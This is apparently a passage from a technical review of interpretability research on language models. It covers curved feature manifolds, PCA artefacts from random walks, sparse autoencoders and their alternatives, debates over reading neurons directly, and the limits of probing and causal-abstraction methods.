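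Rotating the features so that each is near zero for most values made them easier to interpret. Five rotated date features roughly separated the decades, with test R² between 0.34 and 0.44, and many of the 32 place features were concentrated on single states. This does not show that the model has a feature for each state, because rotating any set of smooth waves this way tends to give compact bumps side by side. Evidence for state features would depend on how closely the bumps follow state borders.

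The assumption that η is independent of z is also doubtful here. Gurnee and Tegmark note that songs, films and books are unevenly distributed over time, so a direction that separates songs from books could become part of the estimated time curve. Running the method on each type separately would test this, but it needs a lot of data, perhaps tens of thousands of examples for the largest models, unless PCA reduces the activations first. Adding points from the learned time curve to activations did change the release years the model gave, which is evidence that the model uses at least part of the curve.

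### The night sky

Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, applied a similar procedure to a surface. They took 85 bright stars, all 88 constellations and 15 other objects, such as the Andromeda Galaxy, and put each into 25 phrases like "the closest constellation to X is". They ran the 4,700 prompts through seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters and recorded the activations at the last token. They then predicted each object's position on a unit sphere from the top eight principal components, using a linear regression trained on all the other objects.

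In six of the seven models, all but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, R² reached 0.65 to 0.85 at the best layer, and the median error fell to between 12 and 21 degrees. Random guessing would give a median error of 90 degrees, and a typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich also tested whether the representation was a flat chart, like the maps of latitude and longitude, rather than a sphere. Two stars near the left and right edges of a chart can be neighbours in the sky but far apart on the chart. The researchers modelled the distances between activations as a sum of contributions from the sphere's coordinates and the chart's, and found that the chart's left–right coordinate contributed nothing. An activation's distance from the sphere's centre had no consistent relation to the star's distance from Earth, so the representation is not a three-dimensional map of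 space either.

The finding depends on the choice of phrases. Berdnikov and Liokumovich started with more varied phrases and kept the type that gave better results, which was phrases about an object's nearest neighbours in the night sky. With general phrases such as "X was named after", R² in the top eight components was close to zero. The sphere may therefore appear mainly when the model is about to name a neighbour.

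Leaving out one object at a time is also an easy test. When Betelgeuse is left out, Orion stays in the training data, and the two probably have similar activations because the same answers would fit both prompts. Holding out a whole region of the sky, as Gurnee and Tegmark did with countries, would be a harder test.

It is unclear what the models use the sphere for. When asked directly, the models that reason before answering gave the coordinates of most stars and other non-constellation objects to within one degree. gpt-oss-120b could do this too, even though it showed hardly any trace of the sphere.

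### Waves from a random walk

The most common false positive comes from PCA itself. In a random walk, each point is the previous point plus a random step:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ.

In a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are nearly perpendicular to one another and the walk never really turns back. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that for a long walk of n steps the kth principal component is proportional to

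cos(πkt/n)

and explains a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first three shares are 61, 15 and 7 percent. Writing c for cos(πt/n), the second component is proportional to 2c² − 1, so plotting it against the first gives a parabola. The plot looks like a smooth horseshoe with a turning point halfway along, although every step was random.

The random walk also looks low-dimensional, even though every step goes in a new direction. About 12 principal components explain 95 percent of its variance. *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* (2017) raises the same problem for data on the evolution of influenza.

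Rings can arise in the same way. If a walk returns to its starting point, its principal components come in pairs of sines and cosines with equal variance. For a closed walk through seven points, the top pair places the points in order on a perfect circle and accounts for 66 percent of the variance.

Any data in which neighbours are similar can produce these patterns. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) found horseshoes in the voting records of the US House of Representatives, and showed that they generally appear when data have a hidden order but only short distances are informative. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on a study by Shinn, explains that signals that vary smoothly in time or space have wave-like components even if nothing in them oscillates. *Demixed principal component analysis of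 neural population data* gives a simple example in which many neurons respond with the same bell-shaped signal at slightly different times. PCA then finds a second component shaped like the signal's slope, although there is only one signal.

The curves of months and years in language models are closely related to the random walk. In Karkada and colleagues' theory, the distance between nearby values grows with the square root of the interval, as it does in a random walk, so the first pair of waves also has an upper limit of 61 percent. The average activations for character counts have similar ripples, which *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reproduces by reducing evenly arranged vectors from 150 dimensions to five. The sphere of stars may have the same explanation, since Storan and colleagues' theory predicts it from co-occurrence alone.

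A horseshoe or ring with the values in the right order is good evidence that neighbouring values have similar activations. It does not show that the path between them is smooth, that the two ends of a horseshoe have anything in common, or that something changed at the bend. Inferring a change from the bend is especially tempting in plots of a network's progress during training. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) accepts such a pattern only because a separate measurement, the loss on unfamiliar inputs, shows the same trend.

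### Controls

| Control | What to do | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled values | Reassign the labels at random and repeat every step, including the choice of layer and components | Shuffled labels often score as well as the real ones |
| Surrogate sequences | Run the procedure on random walks with the same number of values, closed if the concept is cyclic | The walks give the same curve and shares of variance |
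| Held-out values | Fit the curve or probe without some values and predict their positions | Predictions fall near the centre of the other values |
| Other templates | Fit on one kind of sentence and test on another | The shape disappears or moves to other components |

A shuffling test works only if the concept has enough values. Four seasons have only three circular orders, so their average activations would appear in the right order a third of the time by chance. *Context Is King* (2026) tests whether a ring is statistically significant by analysing the similarities between activations. Across eight models, its score had a rank correlation of 0.93 with how clean the ring looked under PCA, and 0.83 with how accurately the models identified neighbouring items. Larger models tended to do better on all three measures, which explains some of the agreement.

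Testing a circular probe on held-out values reveals whether the ring exists only in the labels. If seven values have unrelated directions, a probe trained on six of them puts the seventh on the wrong side of the centre, a sixth of a radius away. However, this test does not detect a random walk. In a walk of 100 steps, predicting each point as the midpoint of its two neighbours leaves 3 percent of the variance unexplained. Holding out ten points in a row and interpolating across the gap raises this to about 12 percent, which is still low enough to look like success.

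A random walk also passes the shuffling test, because its neighbouring values are close together, so researchers should compare the real data with surrogate random walks as well. If the two look alike, the data support only the claim that neighbours are similar. A stronger claim requires a property that random walks lack. For example, the distance between values k steps apart grows in proportion to √k on a random walk, but in proportion to k on short stretches of a smooth curve.

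New templates should include changes unrelated to the concept, because these show how large a shift has to be to be meaningful. "Very rainy" was this control for the days of the week. Without it, the small shifts for early and late times would have looked like evidence of a continuous clock.

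## Finding manifolds without labels

Averaging the activations for each value works only for concepts that researchers have already listed. Finding other concepts requires a method that uses only the activations. Most researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which describe activations as combinations of directions and tend to break a curved manifold into pieces. Much of the research from 2026 is about reassembling these pieces or keeping the manifold whole.

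### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that learns to copy activations through a code made mostly of zeros. Its encoder turns an activation x into a code

z = ReLU(Wx + b),

and its decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum,

x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … .

Each Dᵢ is a direction of length one, and the full list of directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts W, b and the dictionary to minimise

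‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ.

The second term is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most numbers in the code to zero. TopK SAEs instead keep the k largest numbers and set the rest to zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, a typical dictionary has 32,768 entries, with 64 active on each token. Researchers or a language model then label each entry by looking at the inputs that activate it.

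This design suits concepts that are directions. On a circle of radius 1, it rewards using far more entries than the two dimensions of the span. Four directions, u, −u, v and −v, can rebuild every point exactly (the opposites are there because ReLU rules out negative weights). But most points then need two directions at once, and the penalty averages 4/π ≈ 1.27 times λ. A point with a direction of its own costs only λ. If n directions are evenly spaced around the circle and only the closest one is active, the average squared error is

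½ (1 − sin(2π/n) / (2π/n)),

which is 18 percent of the squared radius for four directions, 5 percent for eight and 0.6 percent for 24. When Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling until the dictionary had dozens of entries, each active on its own arc.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

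Bhalla and colleagues define what it means for an SAE to represent a manifold well. They model an activation as a sum of points from a few manifolds. If one of these manifolds has a linear span of k dimensions, an SAE *captures* it when at most k dictionary entries, the same ones for every point, can reconstruct the whole manifold to within a small error. For example, a circle spans two dimensions, so it should need two entries.

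Their recovery theorem guarantees capture under four conditions:

- the dictionary contains k entries with exactly the same span as the manifold;
- any two entries in the dictionary have a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1), ignoring its sign;
- the SAE rebuilds points on the manifold with a small error;
- an idealised search procedure computes the codes, in place of the trained encoder.

These conditions are strict. For a circle, the limit on similarity is 1/3, so all entries must be more than 70.5 degrees apart. If eight entries are spread evenly around some other circle, neighbouring entries are only 45 degrees apart, so an SAE that has divided up one manifold this way fails the theorem's conditions for every manifold. The first condition also assumes most of what we want to know, since it is unclear whether training produces the right k entries. The idealised search can use negative weights,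 but a ReLU code cannot, so without a constant offset it needs at least three directions to cover a circle.

Bhalla and colleagues call the alternative to capture *tiling*, in which many entries each cover part of the manifold. In one form, *shattering*, each entry has its own patch and few pairs of entries fire together. In the other, *dilution*, several entries fire at each point and their patches overlap, but no group of k entries covers the manifold. A low reconstruction error does not rule out either form.

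They tested these ideas on artificial data built from 48 manifolds of eight kinds, including circles, spheres, Möbius strips and helices. Each manifold was placed in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space, and each data point was the sum of points from four manifolds. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 dictionary entries, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once, and measured how much of each manifold could be reconstructed from the best k entries for it. This score peaked at about four active entries. With fewer, the manifolds were split across unrelated groups of entries, and with many more they became diluted.

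The best score came with four active entries, which is hard to reconcile with the definition of capture. The manifolds span 2.6 dimensions on average, so rebuilding four of them at once should take ten or eleven entries. Four active entries allow only one per manifold, so even the best score can't mean that all four were fully captured. Regrouping the entries, a later step in the same experiment, worked best with 8 to 16 active entries, a range that includes the expected ten or eleven.

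Bhalla and colleagues found dilution in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 and tried to reconstruct known manifolds, such as those for temperature, colour and years, from a limited number of entries. The reconstructions kept improving well after the number of entries exceeded the dimension of the manifold's span. On the curve of years, some entries fired for years with a particular last digit, while others indicated the decade.

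Goodfire gives an example of how this affects labels. One manifold in a language model arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". An SAE rebuilds it from 23 entries, whose automatic labels include words beginning with "Hor", the word "Corporate" in titles, boundaries between XML tags and the geometry of right triangles. None of the labels mentions rhyme or sound. Someone who read all 23 might notice that "or" keeps coming up, but would probably conclude that the entries were about spelling. Goodfire picked this example, so it doesn't show how often labels miss the pattern so completely.

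### Larger dictionaries

Making the dictionary larger may not help, because the new entries can all go to manifolds that the SAE has already found. Michaud and colleagues describe this with two numbers. Suppose the ith most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that giving a feature n entries reduces its error to n^−β. The best way to divide N entries then gives feature i a number proportional to

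i^−(1+α)/(1+β).

If α is smaller than β, these shares shrink slowly with i, and the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If α is larger than β, nearly all the entries go to the most common features, and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, a dictionary ten times larger finds 6.8 times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, a dictionary with 100 million entries found 3 million features.

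Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs have this problem, because nobody has measured α or β for a real network. The circle gives a rough estimate of β: its error falls as 1/n², so β is 2 if we ignore the penalty. On a D-dimensional sphere, the spacing between n entries shrinks as n^(−1/D), which makes β about 2/D. With α = 0.5, only manifolds with more than four dimensions would then absorb the dictionary. Another reason for optimism is that real concept manifolds may well vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle. When the artificial data varied in this way, the SAEs soon stopped adding tiles.

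### Regrouping the pieces

If an SAE has divided a manifold among many entries, we can try to work out which entries belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped entries that pointed in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues argue that direction is a poor guide, because the two entries that capture a circle can be perpendicular, and entries on opposite sides of a tiled ring point in opposite directions. They instead look at which entries fire together.

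Let sᵢ be 1 when entry i is active and −1 when it is not. The Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets, gives each firing pattern the probability

P(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ).

The number hᵢ accounts for how often entry i fires. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two entries after allowing for all the others, so two entries that are correlated only because both follow a third should have a coupling near zero. If there are just two entries,

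J = ¼ ln [ P(both) · P(neither) / (P(first only) · P(second only)) ].

In each row of this made-up example, both entries fire on 10 percent of inputs:

| Relation | Both | First only | Second only | Neither | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 9% | 1% | 1% | 89% | 1.67 |
| Unrelated | 1% | 9% | 9% | 81% | 0 |
| Shattering | 0.1% | 9.9% | 9.9% | 80.1% | −0.63 |

Dilution produces both positive and negative couplings, so Bhalla and colleagues group strongly coupled entries regardless of sign. They then use PCA to check that the codes in each group vary along only a few dimensions.

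In Llama 3.1 8B, this procedure recovered the manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias without using labels. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* shows two of the entries on the temperature manifold, one labelled cold weather and the other extreme heat. Both labels are accurate, but the temperature scale is visible only when the entries are viewed together. The procedure also found a manifold for how uncertain a scientific measurement is, which the researchers had not been looking for.

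The evidence for the Ising model in particular is thin. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on nine entries from three known manifolds. Similarity of direction failed to separate the manifolds. The Ising couplings did well, but so did the probability that one entry fires given that another does, which is much easier to compute. Bhalla and colleagues describe regrouping as a workaround, because many entries respond to more than one thing, which blurs the firing patterns.

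### Dictionaries built for curved shapes

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need to regroup by replacing single directions with blocks of b directions. Only the k blocks with the longest codes stay active, and the b weights inside an active block can take any value, positive or negative. The length of a block's code indicates how strongly the concept is present, and the code's direction gives the position on the manifold. A circle fits into a block of two directions, and the sparsity rule no longer rewards dividing it up.

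On artificial sums of manifolds, the three versions of this method recovered each manifold with an R² of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with 0.53 for a TopK SAE. But Fel and colleagues generated these data with the same structure that their method assumes. The result shows that training can find the blocks when they exist, but not whether real activations have this form.

For a fairer comparison on DINOv3, an image model, they counted the bits needed to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy. Blocks save bits mainly because fewer active items have to be specified. Specifying which 4 of 1,000 blocks are active takes 35 bits, while specifying which 12 of 3,000 separate directions are active takes 110. The total number of bits was lowest for blocks of two to four directions. Even blocks with room for 16 directions used only about three on average.

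Fel and colleagues' average is of the *stable rank*, which is the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction, and not of the intrinsic dimension. An evenly covered circle is one-dimensional but has a stable rank of 2, the dimension of its span. For more complicated curves, the stable rank can be well below the dimension of the span. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, earlier researchers had found separate neurons for curved lines at different orientations. A single block covered all the orientations. As the line turned through a full circle, the block's output traced waves with one, two and three cycles, which accounted for 59, 18 and 12 percent of the variance. Each wave takes up a plane, so the curve spans at least six dimensions. But if the variance in each plane is evenly split, the strongest direction has 29.5 percent of the total, and the stable rank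 is 1/0.295 = 3.4.

The wave with two cycles is unchanged when the line turns by 180 degrees, which could explain why some of the original neurons respond equally to a curve and its reverse. The sizes of the waves are not far from the 61, 15 and 7 percent that a long random walk would give if it returned to its start, so they show little more than that similar orientations have similar activations.

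Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, keep separate entries but make each one a quadratic function of the activation. On the circle, the function

(u·x)² + (v·x)²

equals 1 at every angle, so one entry can detect the whole ring. Projecting the activations onto u and v then gives the position on it. With a minus sign in place of the plus, the entry detects activations that lie along u and not along v. The autoencoder rebuilds the products of all pairs of coordinates of x instead of x itself, which means that it cannot distinguish x from −x.

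In language models, Dooms and colleagues found that entries combining several squared projections gave a lower reconstruction error than entries with one. Autoencoders with different constraints learned the same subspaces, although their individual entries differed. Dooms and colleagues hand-picked the manifolds they show from Qwen 3.5, including one for years.

The third alternative, in *From Directions to Regions* (2026), divides activation space into regions. Each region has a centre μ and a few directions of its own, the columns of a matrix W, and an activation in that region is approximately

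x ≈ μ + Wz.

A mixture of factor analysers (MFA) approximates a curve as a chain of short, nearly straight regions. It treats each activation as coming from one region, so it fits sums of manifolds poorly. If each activation contains one of seven days and one of twelve months, a dictionary can describe such activations with 7 + 12 = 19 pieces, while a mixture needs a region for each of the 84 combinations. In the artificial test by Fel and colleagues, MFA had an R² of only 0.38. Adding up the contributions of several regions raised it to 0.88, though they call this fix a heuristic.

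MFA does better in Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, a benchmark from September 2026. They sampled points from each recovered shape, put them into a language model in place of most or all of the original activation, and had a second model score the text that came out. The score runs from 0 to 2 and rewards fluent, relevant text that covers the whole range of the concept. These are the results for days of the week:

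| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.61 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| MFA | 1.34 | 1.51 | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| PCA on sentences about days | 1.80 | 1.79 | 1.78 | 1.70 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.86 | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

MFA beat the SAE in three models and did far worse in Llama. Its advantage may have little to do with shape, because Appapogu and colleagues sampled the SAE's points around the origin and MFA's points around the centre of a region. In Gemma 3 1B, averaged over six concepts, MFA scored 1.40 and the SAE 0.99, but random points around the concept's mean activation scored 1.39. A well-placed centre could therefore account for nearly all of the difference in that model. Both methods also needed labelled examples to choose which entries or region to test, so the benchmark does not measure discovery without labels.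 It did not include block-sparse or bilinear methods.

### The case for reading neurons directly

All these methods train a second model, because most researchers had concluded that a network's own neurons were too tangled to read. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped to establish that view, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was a mistake. A famous neuron in InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which looked like unrelated concepts packed together. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape they share.

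Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) had one main job, 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Many jobs that seem unrelated are connected by how the neuron developed. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included.

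*Media Monitor* also reports two critical replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01 percent of leading models' inner workings. Hilton's figure does not directly contradict Cammarata's 90 percent, because we could have a good description of every neuron and still not know how millions of them work together to produce an answer.

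Later studies support parts of both positions. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, concluded that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. In one test, keeping only the most active 7.8 percent of neurons in the selected parts of a Qwen model raised its loss by 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of sampled cases, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually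 requires changing many neurons.

Individual neurons can be hard to interpret even without superposition. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other ways a neuron can respond to several concepts. For example, two neurons could store one concept along the direction (1, 1) and another along (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, so there is no superposition, but both neurons respond to both concepts.

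*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) suggests a way to reconcile the two sides. Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream, the running total passed from layer to layer, but not in the feed-forward neurons. Bhalla and colleagues trained their Llama SAEs on the residual stream, so legible neurons would not remove the need for those SAEs.

Neurons that are easy to interpret individually can also tile a manifold. Each curve-detecting neuron in InceptionV1 has a clear description, but the loop of orientations appears only when we look at the whole group. Cammarata co-authored the block-sparse study that found this loop. Even if the essay's main claim is right, researchers would still have to work out which neurons belong together.

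### Telling a manifold from an artefact

Unlike neurons, dictionary entries are not part of the network, so a group of them can get its shape from the dictionary. For example, if seven entries never fire together, a plot of their codes shows seven perpendicular spokes, even if the activations form a smooth ring. It is better to project the original activations onto the span of the group. When Bhalla and colleagues compared several kinds of plot for days and colours, plots of these projections recovered the continuous shape most faithfully.

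A search through thousands of groups will also turn up some attractive plots by chance. One safeguard is to choose the groups using half the data and plot the other half. Another is to repeat the analysis on random groups of entries that fire equally often. If those groups give similar curves, the regrouping has added nothing. The random walks used as controls for labelled concepts are still necessary, because neither safeguard rules out a curve that reflects only similarity between neighbours.

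We can also check a manifold by training a second SAE and comparing the two SAEs' codes for points on it. Bhalla and colleagues found that different SAEs agreed strongly on these codes but had little agreement in their dictionary directions. We therefore have reason to reject a manifold if its shape is missing from the second SAE's codes, but not if only a dictionary entry is missing. Since all SAEs favour sparse sums of directions, finding the same shape with a block-sparse or bilinear method is stronger evidence than finding it with a second SAE.

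The most direct check is to guess what the manifold represents and make new inputs in which only that property changes. Fel and colleagues did this for a DINOv3 block that seemed to respond to lighting. They rendered twelve 3D models while moving an artificial sun around and above them. The block's response strength followed the true brightness at every height of the sun, and did so consistently across objects. A block that responded to particular objects, or to a particular position of the sun, would have failed this test.

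## Judging what a probe has shown

When a probe predicts a property accurately on new examples, we learn that the activations contain enough information to decode it. The probe can succeed even if the further conclusions researchers often want to draw are all false, for example that the network uses the property, stores it in the form the probe reads, or learned it because it was useful.

### What a successful probe leaves open

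*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that encodes a property without using it. The network is a language model with one neuron added to a middle layer. The neuron has no outgoing connections, and its value is −1 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. A probe can read gender perfectly from this neuron, but adding it doesn't change the model's output on any input.

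Something similar happens in ordinary networks. In Llama 2 7B, Modell could decode the release years of songs, films and books about equally well throughout the second half of the 32 layers. But moving the activations along the learned time curve affected the model's answers much less after layer 15, and not at all from about layer 20. Modell changed the activation at the last token of the title, and by then the model had probably copied the year to later tokens, though a probe could still decode it from the original one.

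A probe's weights can also differ from the direction in which the network stores a property. Suppose a two-dimensional activation contains two properties, a and b:

x = a·(1, 0) + b·(1, 1).

To read *a* without interference from *b*, a probe needs the weights (1, −1), which are 45 degrees away from the direction (1, 0) that stores *a*. Modell's method therefore uses one regression to read a feature and another to find its direction.

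A probe may return numbers that the network doesn't represent. If a model stores the seven days of the week along seven unrelated directions, a linear probe can assign any seven numbers to them. It could number the days from 1 to 7 or return the number of letters in each day's name, and neither result would show that the model stores days as numbers.

Finally, a probe can decode a property before the network has learned anything. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on lists of 32 binary inputs. One task was to report the value of a particular input. A linear readout of the last hidden layer recovered this value with at least 98 percent accuracy while the weights were still random.

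### The tree of life and the tired player

Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* reports that Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, represents how closely species are related as distances along a curved manifold. A critic on a research forum proposed a simpler explanation. Related species have similar DNA, and a model that predicts DNA would be expected to give similar sequences similar activations. If evolution only changed single letters, the number of differing letters would be a good estimate of evolutionary distance. A model could then reproduce the tree without representing ancestry.

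The critic added that a low-dimensional random projection would also preserve these distances. With 200 random directions, for example, the typical error in a squared distance is 10 percent. So finding the tree in a small subspace does not show that the model learned a dedicated subspace for evolution.

The critic's other example was a video game. A tired player reacts late and makes more mistakes, which leaves traces in the computer's memory. A linear probe on that memory could probably distinguish tired players from rested ones, although no line of the program refers to tiredness.

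A defender of the Evo 2 result replied that finding such a compact shape is some evidence that the model uses it. The critic agreed, but considered the evidence weak because the shape would probably appear whether or not the model used it. Suppose a probe succeeds 99 percent of the time when a network uses a property and 90 percent of the time when it does not. If we start out 50 percent confident that the network uses the property, a success raises our confidence to only 52 percent, while a failure lowers it to 9 percent.

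Nothing in the game's program changes when tiredness becomes readable, whereas training a neural network can strengthen a connection to any readable property that helps with prediction. The way training works is therefore a good reason to expect networks to use many of the properties we can decode, and the probe adds little to that reason. Goodfire also tried to separate relatedness from sequence similarity, but the critic thought that this ruled out only the simplest version of the objection.

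### How much a linear probe can fit by chance

A probe with thousands of weights can fit labels that have nothing to do with the activations. In 1965, Thomas Cover counted how many ways of labelling N points "yes" or "no" a linear classifier can reproduce. If the boundary passes through the origin of a d-dimensional space and the points are in general position (any d of them are linearly independent), the number is

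2 · Σ C(N − 1, k), summing over k = 0, …, d − 1,

where C(N − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N − 1. For four points in a plane, this gives 2 · (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 possible labellings. In general, the share is exactly one half when N = 2d.

Many language models have activations with 4,096 dimensions. The chance of fitting random labels then depends on the number of examples:

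| Examples | Chance that a linear classifier fits random labels |
|---|---|
| 4,096 or fewer | 100% |
| 8,000 | 98% |
| 8,192 | 50% |
| 8,400 | 1% |

Gupta and colleagues' experiment on days of the week used 140 prompts and a model of this size. A linear classifier could fit any yes-or-no labels on those prompts, so its accuracy on them would not be evidence that the model represents the labelled property. If we first reduce the activations to eight principal components, the classifier has an even chance of fitting random labels on 16 examples.

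Testing on new sentences only partly rules out memorisation, because a word's activations are usually similar across sentences. A probe can therefore memorise one label per word and apply it whenever the word reappears. By Cover's formula, it could memorise arbitrary labels for about 8,000 words.

### Linear or nonlinear probes

Using a linear probe limits this kind of memorisation, but a linear probe can miss information that a curved manifold represents. Suppose the twelve months lie evenly on a circle, and we want to separate winter and summer months from spring and autumn months. Opposite months have the same label, so their contributions to the slope cancel and a linear regression explains none of the variance. A nonlinear probe can separate the two groups by computing x² − y², where x and y are the circle's coordinates and January is on the x axis, because this value is positive for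 exactly the winter and summer months.

In real models, the loop of months also has ripples, and the ripple with two cycles a year makes this label linearly readable. A linear probe may therefore succeed on the full activation but fail on its top two principal components.

A nonlinear probe, however, can compute an answer that the network has not computed. One of the harder tasks in the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues was to report whether the sum of four binary inputs is odd. If a layer only copies those inputs, a linear regression explains none of the variance in the answer. A small nonlinear probe has only 16 combinations to learn, so it can get every answer right from the copied inputs.

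A linear probe can also compute a property itself. For example, if a layer stores two numbers along separate directions, the probe can add them, so its success does not show that the network does. But a neuron in the next layer could also compute the sum with one dot product. We can therefore conclude from a linear probe's success that the network could easily obtain the property. The more flexible a nonlinear probe is, the less we can conclude from its success.

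Pimentel and colleagues took this further in 2020, pointing out that a network computes its activations from the input, so they cannot contain more information about a property than the input does. A sufficiently powerful probe could compute the property from the input without relying on the network's processing. This makes it much less useful to ask what information a layer contains than how easily the next layer could extract it.

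### Three ways of correcting for the probe

Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks* in 2019. They gave each word a random label, the same in every sentence, and trained a probe to predict it. The probe can succeed at this task only by memorisation. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 95 percent on parts of speech and 90 percent on random labels, its selectivity is only 5 points, and memorisation could account for most of its success.

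Selectivity helps identify probes that are too large, but there is no set threshold for how high it should be, and researchers can raise it by choosing a smaller probe. High selectivity also doesn't show that training produced a feature. In the untrained network above, a probe reads the single input with 98 percent accuracy but could do no better than chance on random labels for new inputs, so its selectivity would be nearly 50 points.

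In 2020 Voita and Titov measured effort as well as accuracy. Imagine sending 1,000 balanced yes-or-no labels to someone who already has the activations. With no probe, each label costs one bit. With a probe, we send the labels in blocks, train on all the earlier blocks, and pay −log₂ p bits for each new label, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct answer. The total is the *description length*. In this made-up example, the same type of probe reads two layers:

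| Labels sent | Layer A, bits per label | Layer B, bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1 | 1 |
| 101–200 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 201–400 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total bits | 180 | 340 |

If a probe reaches the same final accuracy on two layers but needs fewer examples on one, its description length is shorter for that layer. Description length also depends on the type of probe and the number of labels, so it is useful only for comparisons that hold both fixed. A short description length does not show that the network uses the property being probed.

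Elazar and colleagues addressed use directly in 2021 with *amnesic probing*. They trained a linear probe with weights w, erased its direction from every activation,

x ← x − (w·x / ‖w‖²) w,

and repeated this with new probes until none could beat guessing. They then ran the rest of the network on the altered activations. If the predictions suffer more than they do after erasing the same number of random directions, the network probably used something in the erased subspace. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the removal hurt.

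That "something" may be a different property. For example, a network might store a noun's grammatical gender and its ending along perpendicular directions, and the two usually go together. After the first round erases gender, the ending still predicts gender better than chance, so the next round erases the ending too. The network's predictions may then get worse only because it used the ending. Linear erasure also leaves nonlinear traces of a property, as it would with the winter and summer months. A small loss does not prove that the network did not use the property, since Sutter and colleagues note that language models can compensate for missing parts.

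In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) conclude that researchers never settled how to trade off a probe's accuracy against its complexity. They show that the same problem affects methods that intervene on activations.

### The nonlinear representation dilemma

*Causal abstraction* is a way to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Suppose the algorithm decides whether two pairs of objects match in the same way. It first computes whether the left pair is equal, then whether the right pair is equal, and finally compares the two answers. To look for the variable "the left pair is equal", a researcher

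1. runs the network on two inputs and records the activations at one layer;
2. applies a reversible map to both, chosen so that a few of the new coordinates are supposed to hold the variable;
3. replaces those coordinates for the first input with their values for the second;
4. maps the result back to an activation and runs the rest of the network.

The network's output should match the algorithm's after the same swap. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of pairs for which it does. Training adjusts the map to maximize this accuracy, so the map is as prone to overfitting as a probe.

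Most studies allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues prove that with no restriction on the map, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task perfectly. They assume, among other things, that different inputs always have different activations, that each layer can produce every possible output, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm. Under these conditions, a map can act like a lookup table, arranging the coordinates so that every swapped combination maps back to an activation that produces the required output.

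They also trained such maps. On the task with two pairs, linear maps did worse in the third layer, while nonlinear maps were nearly perfect in every layer. Even in a network with random weights, the most complex map reached over 80 percent. In another task, a language model has to complete sentences such as "Ann and Bob found a key, and Bob gave it to". On this task, the nonlinear maps reached 100 percent in randomly initialised Pythia models, which cannot complete the sentences correctly.

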